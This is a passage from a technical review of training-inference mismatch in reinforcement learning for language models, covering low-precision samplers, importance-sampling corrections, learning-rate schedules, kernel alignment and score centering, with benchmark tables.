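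FlashRL, the August 2025 version of this idea by Liu, Yao and colleagues, combined an 8-bit sampler with a 16-bit trainer and relied on TIS to preserve the model's performance. *QeRL* (2025), which describes a 4-bit system, criticizes FlashRL for needing both an 8-bit and a 16-bit copy of the model in memory at once.

*FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller system from NVIDIA. After each update, the system converts the weights of most layers to FP8 in blocks of 128 by 128 and sends them to the sampler. It keeps the output layer in higher precision because errors there directly affect the logits. In the tests, responses could reach 20,000 tokens, and TIS had a cap of 2.

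For the dense Qwen3-8B-Base, FP8 layers made generation 10 to 20% faster. Accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed close to that of BF16 with TIS but was noticeably lower without it. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, generation was 30 to 50% faster, partly because smaller weights leave more memory for the attention cache. An FP8 router in this model raised the KL divergence to about 0.004 early in training. A BF16 router kept it near the level of an all-BF16 sampler, and an FP32 router gave little further improvement.

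Storing the attention cache in FP8 made the dense model's generation 38% faster, a larger gain than from the FP8 layers. Using both made it 44% faster. With a BF16 cache, vLLM had often run out of cache space during long responses and had to interrupt requests. An FP8 cache holds twice as many tokens. The FP8 cache needs new scaling factors after each update, which the system calculates at the start of every round of generation.

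Even with TIS, training with BF16 and sampling with FP8 failed around step 700 in a comparison on the mixture-of-experts model, this time with Megatron as the trainer. The KL divergence rose above 5, and accuracy and response length dropped. Qiu and colleagues suggest that such a model may also need routing replay or MIS, neither of which they used here.

Xi, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Jet-RL*, found much earlier failures when they trained models on mathematics problems with a BF16 trainer and an FP8 sampler. Training matched BF16 with responses of up to 4,000 tokens, fell behind at 8,000, and collapsed after only 20 steps at 16,000. Qwen3-8B, which had already learned to reason, did as well with FP8 rollouts as with BF16 ones on the easy problems of GSM8K, but the base model, which had not, soon fell behind. Xi and colleagues suspect that a confident model is less sensitive to small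 errors, which fits the finding that mismatch is largest where a model has several plausible next tokens.

They call this baseline "naive", and it appears to have had no importance weights. Its result therefore shows the effect an uncorrected FP8 sampler can have, but it does not contradict the successful runs with TIS.

### The same low precision in both engines

The trainer can use the same low-bit arithmetic as the sampler instead of correcting for the difference. In *Jet-RL*, both engines convert numbers to FP8 at the same points and with the same block sizes. The trainer keeps a BF16 master copy of the weights, because small updates would be lost to rounding in FP8. It multiplies matrices in FP8 during the backward pass too, but passes gradients between operations in BF16.

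*QaRL* applies the idea mainly to 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations. For each forward pass, the trainer rounds its BF16 master weights to four bits and multiplies with the rounded values, using low-bit kernels like the sampler's. The sampler then receives the same 4-bit weights. Rounding is a step function, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and exact backpropagation would give the master weights no gradient. The trainer therefore uses the straight-through estimator, which treats rounding in the backward pass as if it had left the number unchanged.

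The table gives average scores after training in the two studies, which used different sets of benchmarks. The FP8 rows come from Xi and colleagues. The 4-bit rows come from Gu and colleagues and are averages for mathematics.

| Format and model | BF16 in both engines | Low-bit sampler only | Low-bit forward pass in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, Llama3.1-8B, 8,000 tokens | 23.2 | 13.0 | 25.2 |
| FP8, Qwen2.5-7B, 8,000 tokens | 56.9 | did not converge | 55.9 |
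| FP8, Qwen3-8B-Base, 8,000 tokens | 63.8 | 60.9 | 62.7 |
| FP8, Qwen2.5-7B, 16,000 tokens | 58.7 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| FP8, Qwen3-8B-Base, 16,000 tokens | 64.0 | did not converge | 61.3 |
| FP8, Qwen3-8B-Base, harder problems | 54.6 | 44.3 | 53.7 |
| 4-bit, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 34.5 | 29.3 | 33.9 |
| 4-bit, Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 43.3 | 40.9 | 43.5 |
| 4-bit, Qwen3-8B-Base | 51.8 | 43.9 | 48.9 |
| 4-bit, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 52.1 | 45.7 | 51.2 |

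Matching the formats recovered much of the loss in every row, but not always all of it. The deficits of up to 3 points in the 16,000-token runs are larger than the roughly 1% that Xi and colleagues give as typical. Their explanation that longer responses cause the failures does not fully fit the results either, because Qwen2.5-7B with an FP8 sampler failed to converge at 8,000 tokens but converged at 16,000.

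Gu and colleagues used TIS for their dense models even when only the sampler was low-bit, so token-level correction did not prevent the loss in those rows. Their last column, however, combines the matched forward pass with a new learning rule. They had found that 4-bit models sometimes write a garbled token in a long response, then continue from it with more garbled or repetitive text. These tokens have very low probabilities, so their update ratios can become very large. When the advantage is negative, ordinary PPO clipping does not stop them from dominating the gradient.

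The learning rule, trust-band policy optimisation (TBPO), uses one ratio for the whole response, as GSPO does, and adds an upper limit for responses with negative advantages. In this 4-bit system, training with GSPO still became unstable and collapsed even when the forward passes were matched.

Qiu and colleagues isolated the effect of matching more clearly. Their run with a BF16 trainer and an FP8 sampler failed around step 700, so they also ran an FP8 trainer with the same algorithm and TIS. This run tracked the run that used BF16 for both and reached a similar final accuracy. Its KL divergence was lower than with FP8 in the sampler alone but still higher than in BF16, because the two engines still used different kernels.

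The success of this run depended on how the trainer stored gradients. The trainer used E4M3 for the forward pass and E5M2, which has more range and less precision, for the backward pass. When Qiu and colleagues used E4M3 for both, training collapsed after about 500 steps. Gradients in the experts' layers had exceeded E4M3's range, and the overflow worsened during the collapse. The divergence between the engines also rose in that run, but they attribute the collapse to the gradients.

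Matching the formats loses some of the speed gained from a low-bit sampler. On the 30-billion-parameter model, Gu and colleagues measured training at 1.4 times the speed of BF16 when only the sampler was low-bit, and 1.3 times when the trainer's forward pass was low-bit too. *QATFactory* (2026) adopts their approach, but its trainer only simulates the low-bit rounding and does its arithmetic in BF16.

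An FP8 trainer can, in principle, save time because it also does the backward pass in FP8. Xi and colleagues report that generation was up to 1.33 times as fast with a 32-billion-parameter model. They also report that, with an 8-billion-parameter model, the training phase was 1.41 times as fast and a complete step was 1.16 times as fast. Qiu and colleagues saw no significant speed-up in their trainer, where loading data, computing rewards and moving weights took much of the time.

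The choice also affects how closely training matches deployment. A low-bit forward pass in the trainer tunes the weights for low-bit arithmetic, which suits a model that its developers will serve in the same format. If they plan to serve it in BF16, a BF16 trainer with a corrected FP8 sampler is a closer match, provided that training stays stable.

### Quantisation noise and exploration

*QeRL* claims that rounding errors can help, whereas most of these studies treat them as harmful. It combines LoRA with NVFP4, a 4-bit format in which every 16 weights share a scaling factor, so it can keep the frozen weights in four bits throughout training and use them both to generate and to score rollouts. The paper reports generating rollouts more than 1.5 times as fast and training a 32-billion-parameter model on a single 80 GB H100.

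According to *QeRL*, rounding the weights to four bits may help training by increasing entropy. The rounding disturbs the logits, and in the paper's measurements the model's token probabilities became more evenly spread. The model then samples unusual continuations more often and may discover better solutions. Ordinary rounding errors do not vary, so *QeRL* also adds random noise to the normalisation layers and reduces it as training proceeds. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after training two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct. NF4 and MXFP4 are other 4-bit formats.

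| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, BF16 | 84.4 | 91.2 |
| LoRA, BF16 | 76.1 | 88.1 |
| LoRA, NF4 | 76.1 | 85.0 |
| LoRA, MXFP4 | 73.4 | 86.4 |
| LoRA, NVFP4 | 83.3 | 88.5 |
| LoRA, NVFP4 and added noise | 83.7 | 90.8 |

NVFP4 beat BF16 LoRA by 7.2 points on the smaller model but by only 0.4 on the larger one. NF4 and MXFP4 also disturb the logits, yet neither beat BF16 on either model. Contrary to the paper's statement, then, 4-bit models did not consistently outperform 16-bit ones, and noise alone probably does not explain NVFP4's result. The added noise improved the 7B model's score by 2.3 points, but there was no BF16 LoRA run with the same noise for comparison, so the benefit may have nothing to do with quantisation.

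Other evidence that low-precision formats increase exploration is weak. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), runs with an NVFP4 trainer and a more precise sampler (FP8 or BF16) reached a mean reward of about 0.95, the same as BF16 training, and their entropy fell as usual. Entropy rose sharply after step 60 only in a run with token-level importance weights, so the correction rather than the format seems to have caused the increase.

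Verma could not test the claim on H100 GPUs because vLLM's NVFP4 kernels run only on the newer Blackwell GPUs. On an H100, vLLM converted the weights back to BF16 when loading them, which removed the memory saving. Verma used NF4 instead and found no statistical difference from BF16 on five benchmarks with a 32-billion-parameter model. This result supports using 4-bit weights to save memory but provides no evidence of an exploration bonus.

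## Controlled tests of whether the mismatch causes collapse, 2026

By the start of 2026, several groups had published graphs in which the mismatch rose as training collapsed. These graphs did not establish that the mismatch caused the collapse. A high learning rate, a faulty reward or stale rollouts can also make training collapse. A failing model then samples more of the unlikely tokens on which the engines differ most, so the collapse itself could raise the mismatch. To test whether the mismatch was the cause, researchers had to change one part of a run and keep the rest the same.

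### A lower learning rate

*Beyond Precision*, published in February, changed the learning rate. It trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems with vLLM and FSDP. Each step used 16 responses to each of 64 problems and made a single update, so no rollouts were stale. The paper measured the mismatch as the absolute difference between the two engines' log probabilities for each whole response, averaged over the batch.

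At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the smaller model's accuracy collapsed around step 300, and the mismatch rose at the same time. The gradient also grew. The useful part of the gradient should shrink as a model learns its training problems, so the researchers took the growth as a sign of noise. Lowering the learning rate to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch down.

A run with a lower learning rate might only take longer to reach the same point, since step 300 at the higher rate corresponds very roughly to step 3,000 at the lower one. The researchers reply that the slow run did not follow the same course over more steps, because it surged suddenly at around step 1,500 instead of climbing steadily. This suggests that the two runs took different paths, but not that the slow one would have stayed stable indefinitely.

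A learning rate of 10⁻⁷ from the start slows early training, when a higher rate is safe, so the researchers wanted to lower the rate just before training became unstable. The number of passes through the training data was a poor guide to when that would happen. With the full data set, the model collapsed after about one and a half passes, but with a quarter of the problems it lasted at least as many steps, or about six passes. Response length was a better guide. In both models it jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100. The T² bound on the gradient error grows ninefold when responses triple in length.

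Their schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. With an interval of 204 steps, for example, the rate is 10⁻⁶ until step 204, half of that until step 408, and so on down to 10⁻⁷. They recommend an interval of 1.8 times the step at which the length jumps. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the length jumped at step 110. Intervals of 125 and 204 steps kept training stable, while 250 steps only delayed the collapse. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the length jumped at step 90. An interval of 160 steps worked best, and with 204 steps the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 declined. The factor of 1.8 is based on six runs with two models, and starting the decay earlier did little harm in either.

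The schedule also stabilised runs that other remedies did not. With most forms of importance sampling, training lasted longer but then collapsed more completely than in the uncorrected run. Token-level MIS was one of these, and adding the schedule made it stable. Token-level TIS prevented the collapse on its own, though the schedule still improved its accuracy. Training in FP16 collapsed much as it did in BF16, which contradicts what Qi and colleagues had found, and the schedule stabilised that run too.

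These experiments show that the size of the updates matters, since the engines were the same at every learning rate. The researchers go further and call the mismatch an optimisation problem. But they did no run in which the engines agreed exactly, so they could not tell whether a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ would have caused a collapse without the mismatch.

### Changing only the sampler

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* compared training runs with and without the mismatch in May. The researchers built a sampler, VeXact, from the trainer's own model code, so it gives every token exactly the same probability as the trainer does. They then trained pairs of runs with the same model, data, reward and settings, where one run sampled with vLLM and the other with VeXact.

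The first tests used REINFORCE, which makes one update per batch and has no clipping that could hide or distort the effect of the mismatch. The larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture of experts and generated responses of up to 20,480 tokens on 64 H100 GPUs. The vLLM run improved until about step 280 and then declined, while the VeXact run kept improving.

| Reward | vLLM before the decline | vLLM after the decline | Reached with VeXact |
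|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 0.574 | 0.255 | 0.753 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.293 | 0.067 | 0.534 |

Both runs used the same learning rate, reward and data, and neither trained on stale rollouts, so none of these can explain the difference. In a mixture-of-experts model, exact agreement also makes both engines choose the same experts, so this pair does not show whether rounding or routing caused the collapse. A second pair with the dense Qwen3-1.7B had the same outcome, so collapse can occur without differences in expert choice.

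The trainer also has to load VeXact's kernels for the engines to agree. If the trainer in the vLLM runs used its ordinary kernels, the runs in a pair also differed in how they calculated the gradient, which could have affected stability.

### Two ways for GRPO to fail

Most practitioners use GRPO or PPO, so VeXact's developers repeated the comparison using GRPO, with four updates per batch and responses of up to 8,192 tokens. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on the 1,460 problems from Qi and colleagues' sanity test. Qi and colleagues chose those problems to suit a different model, so their 95% pass mark does not apply here. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM, both methods of obtaining the old probability failed, in different ways.

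Under recomputation, where the trainer calculates the old probabilities itself, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps. It then partly recovered, dropped again after step 1,610, and was close to zero by step 1,665. Under bypass, which uses the probabilities that the sampler logged, the reward declined once, to about 0.4, and stayed there. The loss showed no large spikes that would have signaled the drops in reward.

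The developers repeated the GRPO comparison with two more random seeds, with a small Llama 3.2 model and with a different set of mathematics problems. VeXact was the more stable sampler each time, so the GRPO results are unlikely to be due to an unlucky run. The developers did not repeat the REINFORCE comparison in these ways.

During the first decline under recomputation, the usual warning signal, the KL estimates K1 and K3, hardly moved in the first 700 steps, although the reward had fallen by half. The developers had calculated both estimates from the update ratio r, which under recomputation contains no information about the sampler. K1 was lower than in the exact run because its positive and negative values cancel. Under bypass, where the ratio includes the sampler's probability, both estimates rose noticeably.

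The developers conclude that KL estimates are not sufficient to indicate this failure. Their evidence applies only to estimates based on r, not to those based on the mismatch ratio k.

### What recomputation does to the loss

The earlier two-token example, with probabilities of 0.5 each in the trainer and 0.6 and 0.4 in the sampler, also shows how recomputation can distort an update. Suppose an update raises the trainer's probability for A to 0.55. Under recomputation, the ratio is 0.55/0.5 = 1.1 for A and 0.9 for B. Its average over the sampler's draws is

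0.6 × 1.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.02.

Under bypass, the ratios are 0.55/0.6 and 0.45/0.4, and the average is

0.6 × (0.55/0.6) + 0.4 × (0.45/0.4) = 0.55 + 0.45 = 1.

Dividing each token's new probability by the probability with which the sampler drew it always gives an average of 1, because the new probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by the recomputed probability does not guarantee this. If both tokens have an advantage of +1, neither is better, but shifting probability towards A improves the objective by 0.02. If both have an advantage of −1, the same shift makes it worse by 0.02. The error, which papers from autumn 2026 call drift, therefore depends on the sign of the advantage.

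VeXact's developers looked for such an error in the GRPO runs. For each token inside the clipping range they calculated

C = −(ratio − 1) × A,

which has the same gradient as the usual loss but is zero when the ratio is 1. They did this twice for the same tokens, once with the sampler's old probability in the ratio and once with the trainer's. In the exact run, the two versions coincided. In the vLLM run, the version with the sampler's probability stayed near zero. The version with the trainer's probability moved apart for successful and failed responses, with a larger, positive shift for the failed ones. A positive C on a token with a negative advantage means that the trainer's probability for it has risen, although the update was supposed to lower it. Errors of this kind can build up over hundreds of steps while the KL estimates from r stay flat.

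### Why bypass fails too

Bypass divides by the right probability, but the gradient still comes from the trainer. VeXact's developers argue that the optimiser improves the model as the trainer computes it, and that some of this improvement depends on the trainer's rounding errors. That part disappears when the sampler runs the new weights, so the model gets worse without any obvious fault in the loss.

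They tested this with Qwen3-1.7B during the first ten steps of training on GSM8K. After each update, they recomputed the log probabilities of tokens from earlier responses and checked whether each had moved in the direction of the advantage. With vLLM, the log probabilities of 17.3% of the tokens had moved the wrong way, and they report that none had with VeXact.

The second figure is hard to take literally, because even with perfect engines, some tokens in an ordinary batch must move against their advantage. Two responses to the same problem often begin with the same word. If one succeeds and the other fails, that word has a positive advantage in one and a negative advantage in the other, and its probability cannot both rise and fall. The test presumably counted something narrower than its description suggests. It shows a difference between the samplers, but only over ten steps and on another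 data set, and it does not connect the tokens that moved against their advantage to the decline in the long training run.

Hugging Face's phantom clipping, in which the mismatch alone pushes tokens past the clipping limit, could also contribute to the failure under bypass. VeXact's developers did not try a wider clipping range, so their runs don't rule out either explanation.

### Corrections compared with exact agreement

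Developers can see whether a correction prevents collapse without an exact run, but they also need to compare it with one to measure how much the correction reduces learning. VeXact's developers compared four combinations of corrections in the same GRPO setting. All four reject whole responses with a large mismatch, and two also use TIS to weight each token, with the weight capped at 2.

| Ratio in the clipped loss | Token weight | Rejection based on | Result |
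|---|---|---|---|
| r × k (bypass) | none | K3 of r × k | lower reward than with k |
| r × k (bypass) | none | K3 of k | higher reward, but below the exact run |
| r (recomputation) | TIS | K3 of k | close to the exact run |
| r (recomputation) | TIS | K1 of k | close to the exact run |

Rejecting by k works better than rejecting by r × k because r × k also includes the change since the rollout, which PPO's clipping already limits. Under r × k, a response can be rejected merely because the model has learned from it. TIS helps because multiplying r by k replaces the trainer's old probability with the sampler's, which removes the skew that recomputation introduces. Some responses match except at certain tokens that differ greatly, and others differ slightly at every token, which may be why the best combinations address both cases.

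The experiment had no run with TIS alone, so it does not show how much the rejection adds. In *Beyond Precision*, TIS alone prevented a collapse, though the paper had no exact run for comparison.

The published rejection formula also needs a correction. It sums K3 over all the tokens of a response and rejects the response if the sum exceeds 0.001. Ke and colleagues later measured an average total of 3.8 nats per response for the same model with vLLM, so that limit would reject nearly every response. The limit makes sense when applied to the average per token, as Li, Liu and colleagues did in trust-region masking.

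### Compiled and eager execution

In October, Ke and colleagues found a simpler way to make the engines agree or disagree. PyTorch programs can run in eager mode, which runs each operation as a separate kernel, or in compiled mode, which fuses neighbouring operations and so rounds less often. By default, vLLM compiles the model and Hugging Face's Transformers runs it eagerly, so a common training setup uses both modes.

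Ke and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with all four pairings. They used GRPO with recomputation and no correction for the mismatch, trained on the same 1,460 problems, and allowed responses of up to 10,240 tokens.

| vLLM | Transformers | Training |
|---|---|---|
| compiled | compiled | stable |
| eager | eager | stable |
| compiled | eager | improved, then collapsed |
| eager | compiled | improved, then collapsed |

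This design removes the doubt about the VeXact comparison. The runs failed only when the two engines used different modes. Each mode of each engine appears in one stable run and one failed run, so no particular way of calculating the probabilities or the gradient can explain the failures by itself. Higher precision does not explain the stable runs either, because switching vLLM to eager mode in the default pairing made training stable even though vLLM then rounded more often.

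Even in the stable pairings, the engines used different kernels and added numbers in different orders, so the KL divergence stayed small but above zero. In the crossed pairings, the divergence rose during the collapse.

Ke and colleagues list several practical obstacles to solving the problem by compiling the trainer. The first compilation is slow, and responses of varying length can trigger recompilation. Some operations do not support compilation, and custom kernels or models split across many GPUs may need extra work.

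### Aligning one part of the calculation

Ke and colleagues changed where the eager trainer rounds by making it keep FP32 intermediates, as compiled vLLM does, in the three parts of the Qwen models they had identified: the RoPE path (including any normalisation just before it), SwiGLU, and the sum and normalisation after each block. They left all other differences between the trainer and vLLM in place.

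The table gives the KL divergence between the engines at fixed weights, in units of 0.0001 per token.

| Model | Default trainer | RoPE path aligned | All three parts aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6.54 | 5.10 | 4.87 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.45 | 7.19 | 6.77 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 3.76 | 3.42 | 3.29 |

Ke and colleagues calculated each part's share of the total 9 to 26% reduction by averaging its contribution over every possible order of aligning the parts. By this measure, the RoPE path accounted for 77 to 92% of the reduction.

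They then trained these three models and Qwen3-4B-Base under four conditions: the default trainer, the RoPE path aligned, all three parts aligned, and a backend with exact agreement. Training collapsed for every model under the default condition and stayed stable under the other three. The DeepSeek model gave the same result on a different set of mathematics problems. Aligning the RoPE path alone was enough to prevent collapse, and it added only 1 to 2% to the trainer's computing time.

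Single runs can mislead, but this pattern is hard to explain by chance. If the alignment made no difference and one of the four runs in each setting failed at random, the chance that it would be the default run in all five settings is 1 in 4⁵, or about 1 in 1,000.

Ke and colleagues don't know why the RoPE path matters so much. They examined where values at the affected places fall between neighbouring BF16 numbers. If the positions are spread evenly, errors from rounding up and down cancel on average. Uneven positions can bias the errors in one direction, which would do more harm than random errors of the same size. For the outputs of matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation, the positions were nearly even, with an unevenness score of at most 0.0008 in a typical layer. The score was about 0.04 in SwiGLU, 0.05 to 0.19 in RoPE, and 0.44 to 0.47 in the sums after each block. But aligning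 the sums helped less even though they were the most uneven, so unevenness alone does not explain why RoPE matters so much.

### Average mismatch and damage

For Qwen3-1.7B, aligning the RoPE path lowered the average KL divergence by only 3.4%, yet training became stable instead of collapsing. The two values are too close for any plausible threshold to separate them. The total divergence per response predicts collapse no better. It averaged 3.8 nats for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base, whose responses were much shorter at the start of training, yet both models collapsed with the default trainer.

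The FP16 run in *Beyond Precision*, by contrast, collapsed. Qi and colleagues had found, on another model, that the difference in log probability over a whole response was about 24 times smaller with FP16 than with BF16. If the reduction in *Beyond Precision* was at all similar, a much larger fall in mismatch failed to prevent collapse. This collapse may also have had a different cause, and training the same model with an exact sampler would show whether it did.

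A November study, *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), varied the mismatch over a wider range by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for 200 steps with different samplers. Ordinary BF16 vLLM differed from the trainer by 0.0008 nats per token, and neither REINFORCE nor GRPO broke down with it in that time. The table shows results for three less accurate samplers, none of which used stale weights. Accuracy was measured on 1,000 mathematics problems outside the training set.

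| Sampler | Mismatch, nats per token | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, with the first and last layers in BF16 | about 0.01 | accuracy fell by 63 points | passed |
| Simulated NVFP4, with the first layer's attention cache in BF16 | about 0.05 | accuracy fell by 59 points | accuracy fell by 15 points |
| BF16, with random noise added to the weights | 0.097 | accuracy fell by 21 points | broke down, with more answers reaching the length limit |

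These runs confirm that a worse sampler can break training that is otherwise stable. But under REINFORCE, the smallest of the three mismatches did the most damage and the largest did the least. The learning rule also mattered. REINFORCE used the reward of 0 or 1 without subtracting a mean, so it was fully exposed to the false push in the two-token example. GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward, did not collapse with the FP8 sampler.

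The same model tolerated far more mismatch when it learned from a teacher model that scored every token. Training quality held up at 0.184 nats per token, more than 200 times the mismatch of ordinary vLLM. Yu and colleagues explain that, unlike a reward for correct answers, the teacher's scores approach zero as the student comes to match it, so the error in the gradient also shrinks.

An average can also hide a few very large errors. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a technical report on a multimodal model, links collapse to single tokens to which the sampler gave a probability above 0.4 and the trainer only about 0.01. The probabilities of the other tokens in the same response differed by around 0.001. One such token adds 3.7 nats to the response's total mismatch. If one response in 100 contains such a token, and the rest of the mismatch is what Ke and colleagues measured for Qwen3-1.7B, the batch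 average rises by only about 1%. The number of responses containing such a token rose with the model's entropy and gradient size, but this is only a correlation. Some remedies delayed the sharp rise in entropy by just a few training steps, and the developers used strict filters to keep such noisy data out of training.

### Whether the mismatch grows during training

*Beyond Precision* describes the mismatch as dynamic because it grew along with the noise in the gradient. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found no such growth in the numerical part of the mismatch. They also count the effect of stale weights as mismatch, but measure it separately by having the trainer score each response with the weights that the sampler used. They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, a number puzzle. With an FP8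 sampler, the numerical part stayed near 0.02 nats per token throughout. With a BF16 sampler that kept its initial weights, the part due to stale weights grew by two orders of magnitude.

The two findings are compatible. Li and colleagues stopped after 40 steps to study runs that had not yet collapsed, whereas the rise in *Beyond Precision* came at around step 300, together with the collapse. The measure in *Beyond Precision* is also a total for each response, so it grows when responses get longer, even if the mismatch on each token stays the same. Longer responses don't explain all of the growth, since Ke and colleagues averaged over tokens and still saw a sharp rise in the DeepSeek model's failed run and a more modest one for Qwen3-1.7B.

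The numerical mismatch may therefore stay roughly constant while a run is healthy and grow once the model deteriorates. This fits the feedback loop that the ByteDance group proposed in 2025, and it would make a rise in the average mismatch a late warning. The mismatch is still more than a symptom, because matching the engines prevented the collapses in the experiments with VeXact and in those by Ke and colleagues.

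The learning-rate results also fit this account. The mismatch adds a small error to each update, and smaller updates add less of that error to the weights, so either a lower learning rate or closer agreement between the inference engine and the trainer can keep a run stable. At the learning rates and run lengths in these studies, the ordinary mismatch between vLLM and an FSDP trainer was enough to cause collapse. However, the models were small, with none above 8 billion parameters except Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion for each token. Nearly all the tasks were mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and Ke and colleagues tested only models from the Qwen family.

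## Corrections that target bias and confidence, September and October 2026

Reinforcement learning can collapse merely because the training texts came from the same weights run on another engine, even though supervised fine-tuning works on texts written by a person or a different model. In September 2026, Marek and Ryabinin investigated the reason for this difference and developed a correction that uses no importance ratios. Yu and colleagues proposed a cap on the importance ratio that depends on the token's probability. In October, Li and colleagues added a method that corrects separately for numerical error and stale weights.

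### A teacher that moves with its student

If successful responses earn 1, failed ones earn 0 and no baseline is subtracted, the policy gradient only trains the model to imitate the successful responses. If the sampler also never changes, this is supervised fine-tuning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, failed responses have negative advantages and the sampler keeps receiving the trainer's new weights.

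To find out what makes training sensitive to mismatch, Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-1.7B on the number puzzle Countdown and shifted the sampler's weights slightly away from the trainer's. When the sampler stayed fixed, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0. When the sampler received new weights after every step, those rewards were the least stable choice, and subtracting the group's mean reward was the most stable. Negative advantages therefore do not explain why ordinary training fails under mismatch. Marek and Ryabinin conclude that the trainer imitates a slightly distorted copy of itself, and that this copy changes with every update to the trainer.

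### Drift

Take one position in a response and hold the text before it fixed. Let s(v) = ∇log p(v) be the direction that makes token v more likely in the trainer, and R the reward that the response eventually earns. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so the average update at this position is

E_q[R·s] = E_q[R]·E_q[s] + Cov_q(R, s).

The covariance is the learning signal, because it depends on which tokens lead to which rewards. The first term, the drift, depends on the rewards only through their mean, so it can be large even when the choice of token doesn't affect the reward. If p and q are equal, the average of s is zero and the drift vanishes. Otherwise, E_q[s] is the direction that reduces KL(q‖p), so when the mean reward is positive, the drift moves the trainer's distribution toward the sampler's.

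Suppose the trainer gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the sampler gives them 0.65 and 0.35, and every response earns a reward of 1. There is nothing to learn, and the covariance is zero. The derivative of log p with respect to the first token's logit is 0.4 when the sampler draws that token and −0.6 when it draws the other. The average push on the logit is

0.65 × 0.4 − 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.05,

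which is exactly the sampler's probability minus the trainer's. If the sampler stayed the same, the push would shrink as the trainer approached 0.65, and then stop.

Each weight synchronisation moves the sampler's probabilities, which are the trainer's target. Suppose the sampler's arithmetic always multiplies the first token's odds by 1.24, and the trainer's probability for that token fully matches the sampler's before each synchronisation. When the trainer's probability reaches 0.65, the sampler receives the new weights and its probability rises to 0.70. After ten rounds the trainer's probability is 0.93, although no reward favoured the token. Real updates are much smaller, and errors that change sign would largely cancel, but even a tiny error can build up this way if it keeps its direction.

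This account fits the GRPO runs in the VeXact study, where training with vLLM contained an error whose sign followed the advantage.

Subtracting the group's mean reward reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the same mean applies to the whole prompt, while drift arises at each position. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, so a success has an advantage of +0.5 and a failure −0.5. After an opening that leads to success 80% of the time, the expected advantage is 0.3. With the two tokens above, the drift is 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 towards the sampler. After a mistake that leaves a 10% chance of success, the expected advantage is −0.4, and the drift is 0.02 away from the sampler. These opposite drifts can partly cancel over a batch, which may be why this choice of reward was the most stable. The drift is still largest where a response has clearly gone right or wrong, which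 is also where the model has the most to learn.

### Subtracting the expected score

Score centering, Marek and Ryabinin's method, replaces s with s − E_q[s] for every sampled token. The average of the new quantity under the sampler is zero by construction, so the drift disappears at every position. In the example, E_q[s] is 0.05 for the first logit. The pushes from the two tokens change from 0.4 and −0.6 to 0.35 and −0.65, and their average is

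0.65 × 0.35 − 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.

Weighting by the full mismatch ratio k also removes the drift, but the usual cap on k restores part of the drift. The centering term needs no cap because it is the same whichever token the sampler draws. A baseline equal to the expected reward at each position would also remove the drift, but estimating that baseline requires a critic.

The covariance still comes from the sampler's distribution. If only the first token earns a reward, the correct push is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Uncorrected training gives 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.26, and score centering gives 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Score centering therefore has a smaller error than uncorrected training, with the opposite sign. Its error grows as the sampler's and trainer's distributions move apart, so it handles stale weights less well than rounding.

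Like trust-region masking, an exact calculation of E_q[s] needs the sampler's full distributions, which would take up some 20 terabytes for a batch of 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens. Marek and Ryabinin therefore log only the sampler's 128 most likely tokens at each position. For all the others they use the trainer's probabilities, multiplied by a constant ρ that makes the total equal 1. Because the trainer's own average of s over the whole vocabulary is zero, the sum over the unlogged tokens can be rewritten in terms of the logged ones, H:

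E_q[s] ≈ Σ (q(v) − ρ·p(v)) s(v), for v in H.

On average, the 128 tokens held more than 99.9% of the sampler's probability in every test except the one with the heaviest quantisation, where they held 99.45%. Logging only 32 tokens worked as well as using the full vocabulary.

The extra time score centering takes depends on the engine. In Marek and Ryabinin's own sampler, its running time was within 1% of the other methods', but they did not measure it in vLLM. Li and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-1.7B with vLLM, found that reporting the top 128 tokens doubled the generation time. A whole training step took 62 seconds with score centering and 53 with token-level TIS.

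### Results under severe mismatch

Marek and Ryabinin compared the corrections using the same learning rule, REINFORCE with group-centred rewards and one update per batch. In the first tests, they trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown and added a fixed random offset of three different sizes to the sampler's weights. DPPO, which limits changes in probability, collapsed at about step 160 with the smallest offset, step 80 with the middle one and step 20 with the largest. TIS was stable with the smallest offset but collapsed at about step 180 with the middle one and step 40 with the largest. With the largest offset, training was stable only with score centering, alone or combined with TIS or MIS.

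The combination applies the TIS or MIS weight to each token, then subtracts the sampler's average of the weighted score. The subtraction removes the drift that the cap would otherwise bring back.

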